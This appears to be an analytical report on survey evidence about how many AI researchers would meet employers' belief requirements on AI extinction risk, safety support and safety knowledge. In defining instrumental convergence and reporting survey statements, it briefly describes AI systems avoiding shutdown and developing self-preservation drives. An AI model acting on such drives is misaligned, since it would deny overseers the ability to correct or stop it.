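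For 2030, the Delphi panel's figure for a single type of risk was about 70 times the institute's figure for AI as a whole. The definitions explain much of this difference. The institute's threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, is about 800 million people, or 800 times the Delphi study's minimum number of deaths, and a large enough financial loss met the Delphi definition even if nobody died. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few high estimates can raise, while the institute's are medians. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line.

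A Delphi-style question would therefore be a poor test of belief in extinction. A candidate who expected an expensive wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks could answer 20% while believing extinction is impossible. We can't work out from the study's mean how many experts would pass at a 10% threshold. Participants also picked the three risks that concerned them most, and even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. As in the UCL survey, asking for priorities spread the experts across many concerns.

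In the institute's results, moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 multiplied the median by about 17. In ESPAI, removing a 100-year limit raised the pass share by only 6 percentage points. An interviewer who asks about "the next few years" will therefore exclude many people who are worried about this century, but asking about "this century" will exclude few who are worried about the more distant future.

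When the institute asked participants to suppose that AI would progress rapidly, their estimates roughly doubled, according to insider.gr. If the estimate for 2100 rose by as much, the median expert would fail a 10% threshold when asked without that assumption and just about meet it when asked with it.

Some employers also want candidates to believe that AGI could arrive soon, and answers to that question depend even more on the wording. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in two ways. It gave some respondents fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. Their combined forecast reached 50% at 17 years. It gave others fixed numbers of years and asked for the probability of HLMI by then, and their combined forecast reached 50% at 34 years. Two interviewers who worded the question differently could therefore conclude that one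 group of candidates expected HLMI in half the time that an equally qualified group did.

### Does the format inflate the estimates?

All these comparisons take people's stated probabilities at face value. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a reason for doubt. In it, experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. Grace and colleagues report that the AI experts gave a median probability of 3% to AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 0.38%.

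That 3% is a probability, unlike the UCL survey's 3%, which is a share of people. It is also closer to ESPAI's results than it looks. The question left out disempowerment and had a deadline, and the tournament had only 59 experts across AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. The 95% interval for the AI experts' median ran from about 0.5% to 10%, which includes ESPAI's medians of 5% and 10%.

The more troubling result came from college graduates with no special expertise. The tournament's organisers showed some of them the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk from AI were nearly a million times lower. A full millionfold drop would turn 5%, or 1 in 20, into 1 in 20 million. If researchers reacted as strongly, almost nobody would pass a threshold of even 1%.

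Critics of ESPAI also object to its framing. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI threatens it. He also objects that some questions tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, and he declined to take part. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the survey asks about extinction without naming a mechanism. O'Donovan and colleagues add that requiring probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for other ideas of what the risks are.

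The 2023 results give little support to the complaints that estimates are high because the questions assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or don't name a mechanism. Of the four questions, only the outcomes question assumes HLMI, and it had the lowest pass share. The control question, which comes closest to naming a mechanism, had the highest. A more specific question might well be better, but it would not necessarily produce lower numbers.

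Katja Grace replies in Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. AI Impacts also disputes the claim that respondents who answer "5%" really mean something tiny. It argues that someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt they had to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that the many answers of 10% or 50% are even harder to explain this way. As far as AI Impacts knows, researchers have observed the huge effect of including example odds only once, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate.

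AI Impacts also argues that if comparing AI risk with other rare events lowered estimates so sharply, people who had thought more about AI risk should give lower estimates, because they would already have seen such comparisons. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people who already fear a danger may think about it more.

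AI Impacts' best argument is the one about whole numbers, and it is strongest at the thresholds an employer is likely to use. Rounding might turn one in a million into 1%, but not into 10%. The argument doesn't rule out that people who would say 2% after comparing extinction with other risks say 10% when they are asked only about extinction and given a blank for a percentage. Nobody has tested this by randomly assigning AI researchers to the two formats. Until someone does, the share who pass at a 10% threshold applies only to questions in ESPAI's format, and an employer who first shows candidates a list of rare events can't assume the same share would pass.

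### The same threshold with different questions

The table applies each wording to 1,000 people who share the views of that survey's respondents. The four ESPAI rows come from one population in one year, so the differences between them mostly reflect the wording. The other rows also differ in who answered and when. Where a survey reported only a median below 10%, at most half of the group can have passed, and the true number may be much lower.

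| What the interviewer asks | Answer needed to pass | People who pass, out of 1,000 | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is human inability to control AI to cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | At least 10% | 510 | ESPAI, 2023 |
| How likely are AI advances to cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | At least 10% | 470 | ESPAI, 2023 |
| How likely are AI advances to cause it within 100 years? | At least 10% | 410 | ESPAI, 2023 |
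| If HLMI exists, how would you divide 100% among five long-run outcomes? | At least 10% on "extremely bad" | 380 | ESPAI, 2023 |
| Is an AI catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war plausible this century? | Yes | 360 | Language-technology researchers, 2022 |
| How likely is AI to kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100? | At least 10% | 500 at most | Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 |
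| How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100? | At least 10% | 500 at most | AI experts in the 2022 tournament |
| What one thing most worries you about AI? | Existential risk, loss of control, disempowerment or a related fear | 40 to 120 | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 answers |
| What one thing most worries you about AI? | Existential risk | 34 | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 answers |

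## Requirements about safety work instead of extinction risk

An employer could ask only whether candidates value safety work, not how likely they think extinction is. Most researchers would pass. In the 2024 ESPAI, 72% of respondents wanted society to prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it does now, according to Portfolio, compared with the 51% who put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or higher. But agreeing that safety research deserves more effort is easy, and far fewer researchers would pass a more specific requirement.

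### Support for safety research

AI Impacts defines safety research as AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems", rather than improving what the systems can do. Respondents also see four examples: making machine learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), research on long-term existential risks, and policy research on maximising the public benefits of AI. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible could want more of all of these except the research on existential risks, and the policy research isn't mainly about risk.

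In 2023, AI Impacts gave half the respondents a fifth example of safety research, finding and reducing bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to the answers. Respondents may have already counted such work as safety research, or they may have paid little attention to the examples. In either case, a researcher whose only worry is unfair hiring software can honestly answer "more", so an employer working on loss of control learns very little from that answer.

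The question can also exclude people who value safety work. Respondents compare the priority they want with the present one, so a researcher who thinks safety is vital but already gets enough attention would answer "about the same" and fail the requirement. If society puts more effort into safety, people can move from "more" to "about the same" without changing their minds about how much effort is right.

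Support grew from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, then to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. The first rise is about four times its standard error, even though only 167 people answered in 2016 and 263 in 2022. The two later rises are small enough to be due to chance.

Support for safety research hasn't tracked researchers' estimates of catastrophe. It rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, while the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes stayed the same. In 2023 support barely changed, but fewer respondents gave those outcomes at least a 10% chance. An employer therefore can't assume that growing support for safety research means more candidates will meet a required estimate of extinction risk.

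### More specific attitudes

A stricter requirement could name a particular problem, such as alignment, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue what people value. AI Impacts showed some respondents one version of this problem, an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might turn patients away.

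In 2023, 41% of respondents called Russell's problem "very important" and another 13% put it "among the most important problems in the field", for a total of 54%. The rest called it moderately important, unimportant or not a real problem. 36% rated it "harder" than other problems in AI, and 21% rated it "much harder".

Their answers about what to work on were less favourable. Grace and colleagues chart these answers without giving percentages, but report that respondents did not generally consider the problem more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. A researcher may call the problem important but think that nobody can make much progress until more advanced systems exist, or that it is so hard that effort spent elsewhere would achieve more. The answers date from October 2023, so some people who thought the work premature may have changed their minds.

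In a group of 1,000 people with the same views, 540 would pass if the employer asked whether Russell's problem is at least very important. Presumably fewer than half would pass if it asked whether working on the problem today is a better use of effort than other AI research. The second question is closer to what a safety employer wants to know.

Researchers can support safety research and still think that many concerns about AI come from misunderstanding. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". In the same survey, 70% of those asked about safety research wanted it prioritized more. These shares total 125%, so if both groups represent the same population, at least 25% of researchers hold both views. An interviewer could wrongly conclude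 that a candidate who dismisses popular fears about AI doesn't value safety work.

Two of ESPAI's scenarios describe powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. In 2024, only 46% and 43% of respondents thought these deserved substantial or extreme concern, according to Portfolio. Requiring serious concern about either one would therefore exclude more than half of researchers, even without asking them for a probability.

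Many researchers who want more safety research don't want AI progress to slow down. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. Since 72% wanted more safety research, at least 38% wanted it without preferring slower progress. Support for a slowdown was similar in a newer but much smaller survey. In October 2026, almost four in ten of the 103 researchers Cybernews surveyed wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. An employer that treated support for a slowdown as part of caring about safety would exclude roughly six in ten researchers.

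### Why approval is different from willingness

The 72% who want more safety research think society should do more of it, but they may not want to do it themselves. A specialist in computer vision, for example, may want governments to fund more alignment research but prefer to stay in computer vision because they find the work more interesting, it pays better, or they think someone else would be better at alignment.

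Neither ESPAI's published results nor those of the smaller survey described below include a question about whether respondents would take a safety job, which leaves a serious gap in the estimate. If 720 of 1,000 researchers support more safety research, the number who would accept a job doing it could be 20 or 400, and we can't tell which from the 72%. Some of the other 280 might also accept, since a person can take a job for its technical interest or salary while thinking that society already gives the field enough priority.

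A survey could fill much of this gap by describing a particular job, including its location and pay, and asking researchers whether they would apply. The result would probably be too high, since people often do less than they say they will, but it would be far more informative than asking whether they approve of the field.

### What researchers know about AI safety

Some employers care less about agreement than about whether a candidate has engaged with the subject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew particular concepts. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.)

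Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where he ran the study. Academics made up 66% of the sample, people in industry 16% and safety researchers 9%. These percentages fit a total of 86 people better than the full 111, which suggests that some people didn't give an occupation and that only about eight were safety researchers.

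The experts also rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own, and tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks and that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system. People in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

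The beliefs in each cluster are too weakly correlated for an employer to sort candidates into two camps. Field links two beliefs when their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. He also doesn't count the people in each cluster, so the clusters can't be used to estimate what share of candidates would pass.

Of the experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If the same people responded to both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both (77 + 43 − 100). An employer who required agreement with the first statement would pass 770 of 1,000 such experts, while one who instead rejected everyone who agreed with the second would pass 570.

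Fewer people would pass a test of knowledge. Field asked about four safety concepts:

- The **AI alignment problem** is the challenge described above.
- **Scalable oversight** means methods for checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people.
- **Instrumental convergence** is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals whatever their main goals are. An AI built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes would both have a reason to avoid shutdown, because neither could finish its task afterwards.
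- **Coherent extrapolated volition** is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

| Concept | Know it well or a fair amount | Know a little | Have only heard of it, or never heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 19% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 16% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 15% | 77% |

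The middle column is 100% minus the other two. It also shows that Field's abstract is wrong to say that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That 21% knew it well or a fair amount, and another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

If an employer required a fair knowledge of instrumental convergence, 210 people in a group of 1,000 like Field's sample would pass, with a sampling error of about 80 either way. That is fewer than the 260 who would pass a 25% extinction threshold in a group like ESPAI's. If the employer required only a little knowledge of the alignment problem, 670 people in the group like Field's would pass.

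These figures probably overstate what ordinary machine learning researchers know, because Field deliberately included safety researchers. If all the safety researchers knew instrumental convergence well, about 13% of the other respondents did ((21 − 9.3) ÷ (100 − 9.3)). Among academics, 70% had at most heard of it, compared with 63% of the whole sample.

A vocabulary test would also reject people who accept the idea behind the term. Of the experts, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, but at most 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. At least 14% therefore accepted much of the idea without knowing its name. An interviewer could avoid rejecting them by describing the concept and asking candidates what they think of it.

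Not knowing a term also doesn't show that a researcher lacks ability. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the standard principle of choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Many of them have probably applied it for years under a less formal name.

Unlike belief, knowledge is something a willing candidate can acquire quickly. It takes a minute to learn what instrumental convergence means, and BlueDot's introductory course takes 30 hours. An employer that searches CVs for safety knowledge could exclude four researchers in five. If it instead sends candidates a reading list and discusses it with them at the interview, without requiring them to agree, it should exclude mainly those who won't do the reading or can't follow the argument.

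### Combining requirements

Many employers want several of these things at once. One might require candidates to put extinction risk at 10% or more and to support more safety research. In the 2024 ESPAI, 51% of respondents would pass the first requirement and 72% the second, but the share who would pass both depends on how much the two groups overlap.

In a group of 100 people, 28 would fail the requirement to support safety research. If all 28 were among the 51 who pass on extinction risk, only 23 would pass both. If none of them were, all 51 would. For any two pass shares *a* and *b*, the limits are:

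- lowest possible share who pass both = *a* + *b* − 100%, or zero if that is negative
- highest possible share who pass both = the smaller of *a* and *b*

If the answers were independent, the share passing both would be 0.51 × 0.72, or about 37%. The true figure is probably higher, since people who see a serious chance of extinction have an extra reason to want safety research. If 90% of them wanted more of it (an invented figure), 46% of the whole group would pass both.

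The same calculation works for other thresholds. The pass shares at 5% and 50% are the earlier interpolated estimates, so those rows are rougher.

| Extinction threshold | Pass on extinction alone | Lowest possible share who pass both | Share if answers are independent | Highest possible share who pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 67% | 39% | 48% | 67% |
| 10% | 51% | 23% | 37% | 51% |
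| 25% | 26% | 0% | 19% | 26% |
| 50% | About 14% | 0% | 10% | 14% |

Requiring a 10% estimate of extinction risk excludes more people than requiring support for safety research. If an employer already requires the 10% estimate, also requiring support for safety research removes at most 28 more people in every 100, and probably fewer than 14. If it already requires support for safety research, adding the 10% threshold removes at least 21 of the 72 who pass, and possibly as many as 49. Those 21 or more want society to do more safety research but consider extinction less likely than 10%. An employer that needs people to value the work, but not to share its forecast, would lose them for no benefit.

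Anyone with the 2023 data could calculate the actual overlap instead of these limits, because at least 1,188 people answered both questions. Of the 2,778 respondents, 2,637 answered one of the three extinction questions and 141 didn't. Even if all 141 were among the 1,329 who answered the question about safety research, the other 1,188 answered both. That is enough to measure the overlap to within about 3 percentage points.

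Grace and colleagues don't report how many respondents both met the 10% threshold and supported more safety research, but anyone can count them from the public answers. Tom Adamczewski has released open-source code for analysing those answers, according to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The published totals for 2023 are 46.5% meeting the threshold and 70% supporting more safety research, which put the overlap between 16.5% and 46.5%, or at about 33% if the answers were independent.

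Adding a knowledge requirement could shrink the pool much further. If only 21% know instrumental convergence at least fairly well, at most 21% can pass all three requirements. If the requirements were independent, about 8% would pass (0.51 × 0.72 × 0.21). This calculation combines two surveys with different samples, so it is only a rough estimate.

The three requirements are probably not independent, because in Field's survey people who knew more about safety were somewhat more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that humans can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 26 people were familiar with it, so the 15% is roughly four people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was weak, at −0.23.

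ESPAI has a much larger sample, but two of its published figures contradict each other if they describe the same group. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave more than 10% to extremely bad outcomes, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. They also give a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which would mean that at least half of them answered 5% or less. Until someone checks these figures against the public data, Field's small sample is the better evidence that a knowledge requirement favours people who are already worried, and it suggests only a modest effect.

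## Whether the survey respondents resemble the people employers want

Every pass share so far describes people who answered a survey, and they may differ from the people an employer could hire. Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited didn't answer, and many good candidates weren't invited because they don't publish at the venues it samples. Non-response could plausibly shift the 51% pass share at a 10% threshold by 12 or 13 points either way. Who was invited matters more to an employer that hires engineers from frontier AI companies, because nobody has published a pass share for those companies' staff.

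### How wrong the 51% could be

In the 2024 ESPAI, 1,489 of the 19,874 people invited (about 7.5%) gave a usable answer to an extinction question, and about 759 of them put the probability at 10% or higher. The share of all invitees who would do so could be anywhere from 4% (759 ÷ 19,874), if none of the other 18,385 would, to 96% (19,144 ÷ 19,874), if all of them would. Narrowing that range requires assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

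These limits are slightly too wide because the calculation includes people whom AI Impacts invited by mistake. If mistakes were as common among all invitations as among the responses, about 15,300 people were eligible, and the limits become 5% and 95%.

The sampling error of 2.5 points is calculated as if everyone were equally likely to answer, so it doesn't include any bias from sceptics tending to ignore the survey. Ten times as many answers from the same kind of people would cut the sampling error to 0.8 points but would not reduce that bias.

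To get a more useful range, we have to assume something about the non-respondents:

true pass share = (response rate × respondents' pass share) + (non-response rate × non-respondents' pass share)

If non-respondents pass at half the respondents' rate, about 27% of the two groups combined pass at a 10% threshold (0.075 × 51% + 0.925 × 25.5%). The table gives other cases.

| Non-respondents' pass rate, compared with respondents' | True share at 10% | True share at 25% |
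|---|---|---|
| The same | 51% | 26% |
| Three quarters | 39% | 20% |
| Half | 27% | 14% |
| A quarter | 16% | 8% |

The result is always close to the share of non-respondents who pass, since they make up more than nine tenths of the total. But the lower rows require a very strong link between belief and answering. For the true share to be 27%, people who give at least 10% must have been almost three times as likely to answer as everyone else (about 14% compared with 5%).

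### Did sceptics stay away?

The 2023 survey may over-represent researchers who worry about AI risk. A commenter on a forum copy of an AI Impacts post about the survey gave the usual reason, which is that many AI researchers don't seem concerned about AI risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently if they had. The bias could also run the other way. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), selection effects may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. But those researchers don't necessarily think AI is safe, since a person who expects rapid progress may fear it more.

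Most of the evidence on who answered comes from the 2023 round, which had a 15% response rate. AI Impacts points out that large surveys typically do no better, and cites an analysis that predicts about 10% for an invitation list of this size. This is a fair defence of the team's effort, but a survey with an ordinary response rate can still be biased.

In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey, but 492 answered nothing and another 141 gave no usable answer to an extinction question. If all 633 would have put the chance of extinction below 10%, the pooled pass share for 2023 would fall from 46.5% to 37.5%. The real effect is probably much smaller, because visitors could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and only the third mentioned extinction.

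A larger bias would have to come from the roughly 15,200 people with working email addresses who never opened the survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", but it linked to earlier surveys and named some of the researchers and their institutions. Anyone who followed AI news could have recognised the project, and recognition becomes more likely with each round.

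In 2022, Katja Grace tested whether the institutions' names made a difference. She sent invitations with various combinations of logos, including those of the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI. All the combinations got response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment. Even a careful experiment of this kind could miss a bias, because a logo that attracted worried people and put off an equal number of sceptics would change the pass share but not the response rate.

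AI Impacts first offered $50 to a random 5% of the people on its 2023 survey list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Payment should reduce bias, because it gives people a reason to take part even if they don't care about the subject. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so the reward was worth almost $190 an hour. That would be generous for a doctoral student, but an alignment researcher on $350,000 a year already earns about that much. Grace and colleagues report how payment affected the response rate but not whether it changed the answers, which would be a more direct test for bias.

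Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

Some of these gaps are large, but correcting for them would barely change the pass share. Women make up about a tenth of the people invited, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. If their pass share was 30 points lower than men's (an invented figure), correcting for the missing women would lower the total by about 1 point. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk. If their pass share was 10 points higher than other people's (also invented), correcting for the missing respondents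 would raise the total by a little under 1 point.

This check is reassuring about the traits it covers, but Grace and colleagues could compare only what they could find online. People sceptical of extinction risk from AI may still have been less likely to answer than others with the same job, country and citation count.

**Prior interest.** If the survey had drawn a large number of people with a strong interest in AI risk, many respondents should have thought about the subject at length. Only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if everyone in the second group passed at the 10% threshold, removing them all would lower the 2023 pass share from 46.5% to about 40%, so enthusiasts can't account for most of the people who passed.

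The 10.3% counts only respondents who chose the highest of five answers, which the survey described as having a particular interest in the subject. Grace and colleagues give a total of 1,113 for the top two answers, or about 40% of respondents. If that number is right, another 30% or so had thought about the subject enough to have their own views.

AI Impacts argues against a large bias mainly by pointing out that respondents who had thought little about AI's impacts gave the same 5% median as the whole sample. This is good evidence that activists didn't create the median, but much weaker evidence about how many respondents would meet an employer's 10% threshold.

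Comparing the share of each group that passes at the 10% threshold would be a better check, but the published figures for the outcomes question are doubtful. They clash with the medians, and they don't fit the overall result that 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. If 34% of the 621 people who had thought little passed, and 71% of the 1,113 who had thought a lot, those two groups would account for almost all of that 38%. At most about 3% of the roughly 970 people in between could then have passed, which is hard to believe.

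Some people refused to take the survey on principle, including Thomas Dietterich, who objects to how it frames extinction. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined say why. Only 12 did, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. AI Impacts says this kind of informal poll suggests that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away for such reasons, but doubts the figure is that high. If it were, and none of those people would meet the belief requirement while the other non-respondents matched the respondents, the 2024 share who meet it would fall from 51% to 46%. Twelve volunteers are far too few to support the 10% figure, and people who said they had no time might have found time for a subject they considered urgent.

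### A plausible range for published authors

None of these checks measures what non-respondents believe, but together they make the lowest rows of the table unlikely. The biggest measured gap in participation, for industry workers, is a rough guide to how much belief might affect who responds. If researchers whose estimates are below 10% were only 0.6 times as likely to answer as those at or above it, the true pass share in 2024 would be about 38%. If the bias were equally strong in the other direction, the share would be about 63%.

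That range is a judgement, and belief could affect participation more than workplace does. Self-selection can produce much higher estimates when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI answered nearly the same question as ESPAI's basic one and gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began, compared with 16.2% in the 2023 ESPAI. The audience also differed from ESPAI's respondents in other ways and answered more than two years later, so self-selection does not explain the whole gap. AI Impacts' vague invitation should prevent most of the effect of self-selection.

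Non-response could also explain the rise in the pass share from 46.5% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. The response rate fell from 15% to 10% over the same period. If researchers who would pass became about 20% more likely to answer relative to everyone else, the pass share would rise by that much even if no one had changed their mind.

AI Impacts concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggests estimating its size by paying some people much more than $50 to respond. A much smaller survey could do this. If a team picked 300 non-respondents at random and persuaded 180 of them to answer, the worst-case limits on the share of non-respondents who would pass would be 40 points apart, before sampling error, instead of the current 100.

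### Qualified people who never got an invitation

Even if everyone invited had responded, the survey would cover only published authors. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited people who had published at one of its six venues in 2023. That list omits an engineer who joined a frontier company in 2021 and hasn't published since, as well as a student whose first paper appeared in 2025. It also includes many people a safety employer would never approach, since AAAI and IJCAI cover a wide range of AI topics and one paper is enough to qualify.

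Engineers at frontier companies are probably the most important omission. Portfolio reports the survey team's view that researchers at these companies are probably under-represented because the companies publish less and less at the six venues. The researchers who do publish may also be less likely to answer the survey, if they behave like other industry workers.

Publishing is also a poor test of who can do the work. Google DeepMind's advertisement for its safety team, for example, doesn't require papers. A safety team may need someone who can keep a large training run going, even if that person has never published at NeurIPS.

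### Region, workplace and venue

If belief hardly varied between groups of authors, we could apply the 51% to other researchers with more confidence. Grace and colleagues don't report what share of each group passes at 10%, but they do report some group medians for the 2023 extinction questions, which limit what those shares could be.

| Group | Median estimate | Share who pass at 10% |
|---|---|---|
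| First degree in Asia | 10% | At least half |
| First degree in Europe | 5% | Half at most |
| First degree in North America | 5% | Half at most |
| Works in academia | 5% | Half at most |
| Works in industry | 5% | Half at most |

Among those who forecast HLMI and whose region is known, 39% took their first degree in Asia. If the same was true of the people who answered the extinction questions, and at least half of that Asian-educated group passed, then at most 44% of the rest did, since 46.5% passed overall. If 60% of the Asian-educated group passed, only 38% of the rest did. An employer who hired mainly people educated in Europe and North America should therefore expect a somewhat lower pass share than the overall figure. These figures are based on where people studied, so they don't mean that an employer in California would have a smaller pool than one in Singapore.

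The equal medians for academia and industry are only weak evidence that similar shares of each group would pass. Both medians could be 5% even if 20% of industry researchers and 48% of academics passed at 10%. On the outcomes question, the two groups also gave the same median probability to extremely bad outcomes, while industry researchers gave a slightly higher one to extremely good outcomes (12.75% compared with 10%). That fits a small difference in outlook, but it doesn't show how many in either group would pass. "Industry" here also includes any company whose staff published at the six venues, so frontier companies may be a small part of it.

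The comparison between venues also doesn't show whether an employer would find more candidates who pass by recruiting at NeurIPS or at AAAI. The table that Grace and colleagues offer as evidence that authors from the old and new venues think alike covers only forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of HLMI differed by about three months, but people can agree on when HLMI will arrive and disagree about whether it will be dangerous.

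### What we know about staff at frontier companies

Employees of frontier companies have spoken much more openly about AI risk in 2026. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some co-founders, signed an open letter urging the American government to coordinate a global slowdown, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, reportedly has more than 1,100 employee signatures.

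That is a large number of people, but we can't turn it into a pass share. To calculate even the share who signed, we would need to know how many employees had the chance to. With invented totals of 10,000 and 5,000, for example, the share would be 11% and 22%. We would also need to know what the signatories believe about extinction. A person could want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or unemployment and give extinction a 1% chance. Another could give it a 30% chance but not sign, perhaps because they distrust the government or fear for their job. In the 2024 ESPAI, 51% of respondents passed at 10% but only 34% preferred slower progress, so support for a slowdown is clearly a different test.

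Several current and former employees of AI companies have given their own estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His overall estimate could be much lower if he thinks either is likely.

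Hubinger, Nanda and Irving would meet a 10% threshold, but we know their estimates because they made them public. An engineer who thinks the risk is 0.1% has less reason to announce it, and reporters have less reason to write about it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, claimed that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His impression is some evidence, since he has worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But "could" is compatible with a 1% chance, and he may have talked mostly to colleagues who shared his concerns.

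Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published a more organised collection of views. It recorded interviews with 22 people and has released 12, all with current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade says the sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed to be interviewed had something they wanted to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Only one of the 12, former employee Jeffrey Ladish, comes from Anthropic.

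The number of safety staff interviewed is a problem for our estimate because some of them may have had to meet a belief requirement to get their jobs, as members of Google DeepMind's safety team presumably did. Using their views to estimate how many candidates would pass the requirement would be circular. Employers need to know about engineers who have not yet applied for safety work, and the interviews mostly leave them out.

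It is unclear whether frontier staff are more or less worried than published authors. They see the newest systems first, and some joined because their company talks about the danger. But people who think building AI is likely to end in catastrophe may refuse to join these companies or may leave. Ladish left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his own work reduced the risk.

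Two other research projects include people from frontier companies but don't fill the gap. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from these companies and universities. It describes researchers as divided about the risks and is useful mainly for the reasons they give. Even if all 25 worked at frontier companies and were a random sample, a pass share near 50% would have a sampling error of about 20 points. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute panel that answers numerical questions every month and includes technical staff from frontier companies. The panel's headline results combine their answers with those of economists and other experts, so a separate breakdown for company staff would be more useful here.

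The closest thing to a systematic staff survey comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps employees who want to report dangers. AIWI has invited any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta to answer questions about their concerns and how they can raise them. It has a procedure for checking that respondents work at these companies and promises a report on the findings. Worried employees have the most reason to answer a whistleblowing group, and non-technical staff can also take part, so even a high level of concern would be hard to generalize to engineers.

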